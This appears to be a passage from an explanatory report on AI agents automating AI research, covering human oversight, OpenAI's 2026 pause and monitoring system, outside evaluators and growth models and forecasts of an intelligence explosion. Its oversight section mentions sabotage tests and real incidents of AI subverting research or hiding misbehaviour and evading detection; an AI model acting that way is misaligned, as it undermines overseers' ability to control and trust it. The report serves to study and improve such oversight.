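Whether an AI agent can be compared to a compiler depends on how reliable it is. A compiler, which translates a program into a processor's instructions, follows fixed rules, and decades of use have exposed most of its faults. An AI agent has to interpret what a person wanted and may do so differently each time. People can stop reading an agent's output only if they have another good way to tell whether it is right. Testing a GPU kernel's output and speed provides much of the necessary checking, but not all of it, as the AIDE² experiments showed. Checking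 a choice of training data requires judgement.

AI can also direct people's attention to the changes that most need it. A quarter of the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* used AI to decide where to concentrate. If half of the 60 flaws that pass AI review in the worked example were in the tenth of changes that AI ranked as riskiest, people reading that tenth would catch 15 flaws instead of 3, leaving 45. The ranking is least helpful for shared blind spots, because a flaw the model can't detect doesn't make a change rank as riskier, so a company would still need to check some changes at random.

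Preserving human understanding may be harder than keeping the error rate from rising. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not much faster. The developers were learning something new, so experienced researchers may lose less. But a company also needs new researchers who can eventually check the agents' work.

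### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people check as much as before, for instance because agents make more decisions or because each decision has larger consequences. Of the 14 measures they propose for tracking AI R&D automation, these bear most directly on scrutiny:

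| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage tests | How often its checks catch an AI told to subvert research | Artificial conditions |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run, and the oversight of it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output | Time is a poor guide to attention |
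| Retrospectives | Later-discovered flaws in AI output, by level of review | Some flaws never come to light |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | AI may evade detection |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the list |

Chan and colleagues think permission lists, time records and surveys about major decisions are the easiest to start with. A permission list would also show whether AI is allowed to approve its own changes, so outsiders could tell which of the four steps a company had reached.

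Retrospectives would take the most effort but come closest to testing the argument about declining scrutiny. A company would compare the flaws later found in changes reviewed only by AI with those found in changes that people also read. It would have to choose at random which changes people read. Otherwise people would probably read the riskiest ones, and human review might seem to make code worse.

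OpenAI and Anthropic both publish data on automation and human intervention, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has set a level at which these figures would trigger limits.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI restored some human scrutiny after a serious security incident involving its own agents. On 20 July it shut down the service that training runs use to execute code, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that the safeguards worked.

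OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

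People in this system still look only at exceptions and depend on AI to find them. But when they are unsure, the work stops, whereas an unread code change goes through. The cost may also explain why companies don't monitor everything this closely by default.

Changes in compute use show the limits of restricting one model. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply after the July shutdown while teams adapted. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, compute used for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while compute used for other models rose by 17.2%.

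OpenAI says the increase in computing power used for research on other models offset about 85% of the decline for Astra-class models. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only around 2%. The restrictions gave staff more control over the riskiest model, but most of the freed computing power went into research on other models. A pause meant to give human reviewers time to catch up would therefore have to cover more than one model, or limit total computing power.

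### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to give outside evaluators internal access to check their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR.

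Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of acceleration.

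The assessors' independence depends partly on who pays them. Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic pays its other main embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

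Six evaluators can examine whether Anthropic's checks work as it claims, follow how it makes decisions, and question staff, but they can't read the code that its engineers no longer have time to read. Anthropic says it wants to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. That would achieve less if the company's own understanding were declining, because evaluators could know as much as the staff and still know little about the code.

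Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to address this. Outside auditors would pick a recent piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice without help from AI. As a group, those people would have to understand the work's design, how it behaves and why they made the main choices. They would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that fully. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gaps in their understanding.

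A modest number of audits could detect a widespread problem. If a share f of all work would fail and auditors choose n pieces at random, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would need to look first at work with warning signs, such as large changes that people approved without comment. Comprehension audits are still only a proposal, and a company could weaken them under competitive pressure. Bodkin and colleagues think an outside mandate covering all the competing companies would be the strongest protection against that.

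## Growth models and forecasts: whether the gains compound

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This is a single change of pace, after which progress could continue at the new speed, slow down as the easy improvements run out, or keep getting faster because each model speeds up work on the next. Economists consider the same three possibilities for technology in general, and most published models of recursive self-improvement borrow an equation from their work.

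### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. Let R be research input, such as the number of researchers. The standard equation is

dS/dt = c · R^λ · S^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve. The returns to research are r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

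While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R would rise in step with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ exceeds β, which means r is greater than 1. Many researchers call this accelerating growth a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no extra hardware.

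With λ = 1 and r = 2, β is 0.5, and each doubling of S takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.7, times as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, β is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 21 years |
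| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in 3.4 years, which is impossible, so some limit outside the equation must stop the growth. When r is close to the threshold, early growth looks similar on either side of it. The first three doublings take 3.5 years at r = 0.83 and 2.7 years at r = 1.2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short and noisy record.

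AI can still speed up research a great deal when r is below 1. Handing the work to AI could cause a large one-off jump in R, followed by years of fast but slowing progress. Gains would keep coming, but none would speed up the next. The log-linear trend in some self-training experiments can't show whether gains compound, because it relates gains to pretraining compute, not research input.

### Published estimates of r

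If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the first divided by that of the second. Both rates are hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gets its best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. Its estimate of r for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

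Epoch AI also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimates of returns to research were all above 1, compared with around 0.3 for the whole US economy. However, Epoch based each estimate on a single average rate of progress and measured research input only by the number of people publishing papers. Returns to software research seem unusually high, which is one reason to take an explosion in software more seriously than one in an industry such as farming.

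Later work has not narrowed the range much. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used counts of published papers again. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, based its estimate on computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared these figures with a new one for language models:

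| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one range lies wholly above 1, and Ho and Whitfill do not trust it much. Counting papers on language models misses work that spilled over from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision. Counting only AI companies' staff and chips leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. The only measure of output is an average rate of progress, and reasoning models may have changed that rate.

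They also tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, research input grew 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. That puts r at about 0.96, half the estimate from published papers for the same kind of model.

The equation may also be wrong for this purpose. It contains no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so an enormous number of AI researchers would produce enormous progress at once, whereas in practice they would have to wait for experiments to finish. It also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers.

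### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli therefore splits S into efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of a chip on research tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers they can support doesn't grow.

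The efficiency estimate, 1.07 in the table, is based mainly on how fast the computing cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. The capability estimate is higher, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on the growth of METR's time horizon, with just under half of that growth attributed to software and the rest to compute. METR's newer, faster doubling time would raise the capability estimate but would not change the efficiency estimate, which is the tighter constraint.

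In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within published ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect published evidence, much of which is poor. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases is more robust. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. AI companies could measure that rate on their own models, but outsiders have to infer it from prices and old training data.

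### Experiment compute as a second input

So far R has meant researchers, human or artificial. Even Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. Suppose labour L and experiment compute K matter equally, and both start at 1. Economists often combine two such inputs with the formula

R = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can substitute for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1−ρ). At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the research input. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and R approaches 2, no matter how capable the researchers are.

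| Elasticity | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when labour increases tenfold and a very large one when it increases a thousandfold. A company could therefore see AI speed up its research for some time before learning whether compute will stop the process.

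At an elasticity of 1, fixed compute puts no ceiling on research input, but it still makes an explosion harder to reach. If labour and compute have equal weights, research input rises only with the square root of labour, so r must exceed 2 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of only a third, which raises the threshold to 3. None of the central estimates above exceeds 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If its relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of 2.58 uses six times as much. The estimate for these companies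 was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of raw compute. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, it has become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. On that assumption, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

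Both figures come from 27 yearly observations, and the least reliable input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The fraction would not matter if it stayed constant, but any change over time would distort both figures, particularly the second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, so the fraction is in dispute even for the company and year it came from.

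### Whether better experiments loosen the limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits AI progress less than economic estimates suggest. Those estimates mostly come from industries such as manufacturing and imply ceilings of 2 to 100 times the present speed. They measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, but not of making those workers much smarter or faster at thinking. In a small survey of AI researchers, the median guess was that making every colleague as good as the company's best would speed up progress sixfold.

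More specifically, it argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Abundant AI labour could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10 times the present speed is implausible, and puts the most likely elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Limited compute would then do little to slow an explosion in its early stages, though it could well slow it later.

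Sceptics answer that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which better algorithms do not increase. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument that not all progress requires such large experiments, but it is weaker evidence about progress with fixed compute, because researchers had far more total compute each year throughout that decade.

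Small experiments help only if their results hold at larger scales. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson) reports that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In the extreme case it describes, better algorithms stop raising capabilities once training compute stops growing.

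Events at Anthropic offer a rough check on the elasticities in the table. Cotra infers that AI has made research there two to three times as fast without faster growth in compute. If so, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights is too low, because it caps the speed-up at a factor of two. But a speed-up of this size is compatible with every other row, including those in which compute would soon become a serious obstacle. The check also depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up.

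In practice, compute will not stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop can help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The loop is slower than software improvement because it requires building data centres.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating every part of the process by asking how much more productive research becomes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which Anthropic modelled its own. They estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If r is 1, as they assume, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per point, for the loop to sustain itself.

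Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from AI in early 2026. If AI gave no uplift when 3.7 Sonnet was released, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the 15% standard over the same 16 points would have required research to become more than nine times as productive.

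On these figures, the loop was not sustaining itself, even under generous assumptions. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which the tools improved enormously, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

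There is almost no direct evidence on the quantity that matters most in these forecasts, which is how much research productivity responds to better AI models. AI companies do not publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and the division is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of r that count only staff leave out this new input, so they become less reliable as AI does more of the research.

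The acceleration could also be temporary. If AI improves only some parts of the software, the other parts eventually limit the pace of progress. A chip routine that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities needed to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so an acceleration in AI research need not spread beyond it.

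### Feedback from one generation to the next

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the problem somewhat like the spread of an infection. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Self-improvement compounds if each small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of systems. The number that decides this is

reproduction number = χ · a / σ.

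Here a, the strength of the feedback, is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity. The term χ is the fraction of that increase that reaches the successor after review, testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress.

Suppose a new model could make research 3% more productive, but half of this gain is lost because people can't check the agents' results quickly enough, so productivity rises by only 1.5%. If further progress becomes 1% harder as the easy ideas run out, the reproduction number is 1.5 and the gain grows with each generation. If progress becomes 2% harder, the number is 0.75 and the gain shrinks. When everything transfers to the successor, a and σ play the same roles as λ and β in the growth equation, and the reproduction number is r.

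How fast gains compound also depends on the length of each cycle, because a gain cannot feed back until a company has built it into a working successor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, a small lead can grow at most 1.5 times per cycle, or 2.25 times a year, however much the company spends on research. Shortening the cycle raises the yearly limit but does not change whether the reproduction number is above or below 1.

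Adding staff or chips speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model without changing the reproduction number either. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of compounding. A company could double its pace just by spending more, even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself. It could also cross the threshold for self-sustaining feedback and see almost no change at first. METR's doubling could fit either case. To tell them apart, a company would need to measure how much each generation of models contributes to the next.

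Rising difficulty can also end a period of compounding. Burtsev assumes that each approach to AI has a limit, and that improvements become much harder to find as researchers near it. The reproduction number then falls below 1 again. A new kind of model could move the limit and start another period of compounding.

Organisations also learn from one another by publishing research, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. If three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, none can sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gets 0.2 from each of the other two, the number for the group is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1, and the gains compound across the industry. METR's study of a single company could not detect this, and a company that judged its own loop to be safely below the threshold of 1 could still be part of an industry-wide loop above it.

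Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that start in 2026. Without feedback, AI reaches human-level general ability after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback, human-level ability takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows in less than six months. These scenarios are not forecasts. The 24 years come from expert surveys, and Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce a range of outcomes because no data yet constrain them. Feedback shortens the second interval far more than the first, so people who roughly agree about when AI will reach human level can still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will follow.

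### Dated forecasts

The earliest date comes from Cotra, who wrote in November 2026 that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra notes that this is much sooner than most outside researchers have projected, including the AI Futures Project. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI reaching superintelligence in 2027 by improving itself. The scenario follows one possible course of events in detail, so its date is not the same as a median estimate.

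Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel changed position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), and a major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper behind the chess estimate of r, gave later dates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

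The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper's dates are conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's extrapolation | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | By November 2027 |
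| *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without help | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
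| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may set partly to motivate staff and attract investors. Its milestone is also the vaguest, because an "automated AI researcher" could mean anything from a capable junior colleague to a replacement for the research team.

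### Why the dates differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different milestones. Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% refer to almost the same deadline, but an AI system could build its own successor without being better than every human expert, and without r exceeding 1. The successor might be only slightly better and take just as long to build the next one. The same person could therefore consistently hold both views. Erdil's two figures are also compatible, since a 20% chance of a very fast outcome still allows a median of 2040.

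Cotra's extrapolated date for superintelligence is about 20 years earlier than the panel's date for its milestone, and the difference in milestones can't explain the gap. Superintelligence would presumably outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, so it should arrive no earlier than the panel's milestone. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and some members might answer differently now. Members also disagreed with each other. In the panel results that Burtsev cites, which cover 205 experts, the middle half of the dates ran from 2039 to 2065.

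Most of the remaining gap concerns whether gains compound. Cotra reasons that better models will speed up researchers even more, so a pace that has already doubled should keep rising. This requires the extra speed to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is meant to measure whether it does. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and METR's single faster rate is not enough to settle the question. The extrapolation shows what would follow from strong compounding, but the case for expecting compounding that strong is still weak.

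People who agree about r can still disagree about how much compute will limit progress. Forethought puts the chance at about 60% that, once AI can do all of AI research and development, software improvements will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one. In its discussion of compute bottlenecks, Forethought gave a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. At recent rates, an increase of that size takes about four and a half years, so the second forecast is for somewhat more progress. Someone who expects the elasticity of substitution to be as low as it is in manufacturing would put both chances much lower, whatever their estimate of r.

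These probabilities also depend heavily on personal judgement. A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half of the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the mathematics would make rough guesses look like measurements. The same concern applies to most of the models described here, including those that point to slow progress.

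Patel's forecast depends more on research judgement, where AI agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. If skill in mathematics carries over to choosing research questions, a couple of years is plausible. Otherwise, AI progress on narrow tasks could accelerate for years while people still set the direction. In that case, the panel's milestone, which covers every kind of office work, could still be far off even after OpenAI had met its goal.

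Forecasters have had little success so far. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. About a year later, METR estimated that progress had already doubled at one company. The two measures differ, and the estimate covers only one company, but a doubling this early makes the forecasts look too low. Cotra's extrapolation can be tested sooner. If the acceleration is compounding as strongly as it implies, the scores of Anthropic's next few models should rise well above the 1.9-fold trend during the first half of 2027.
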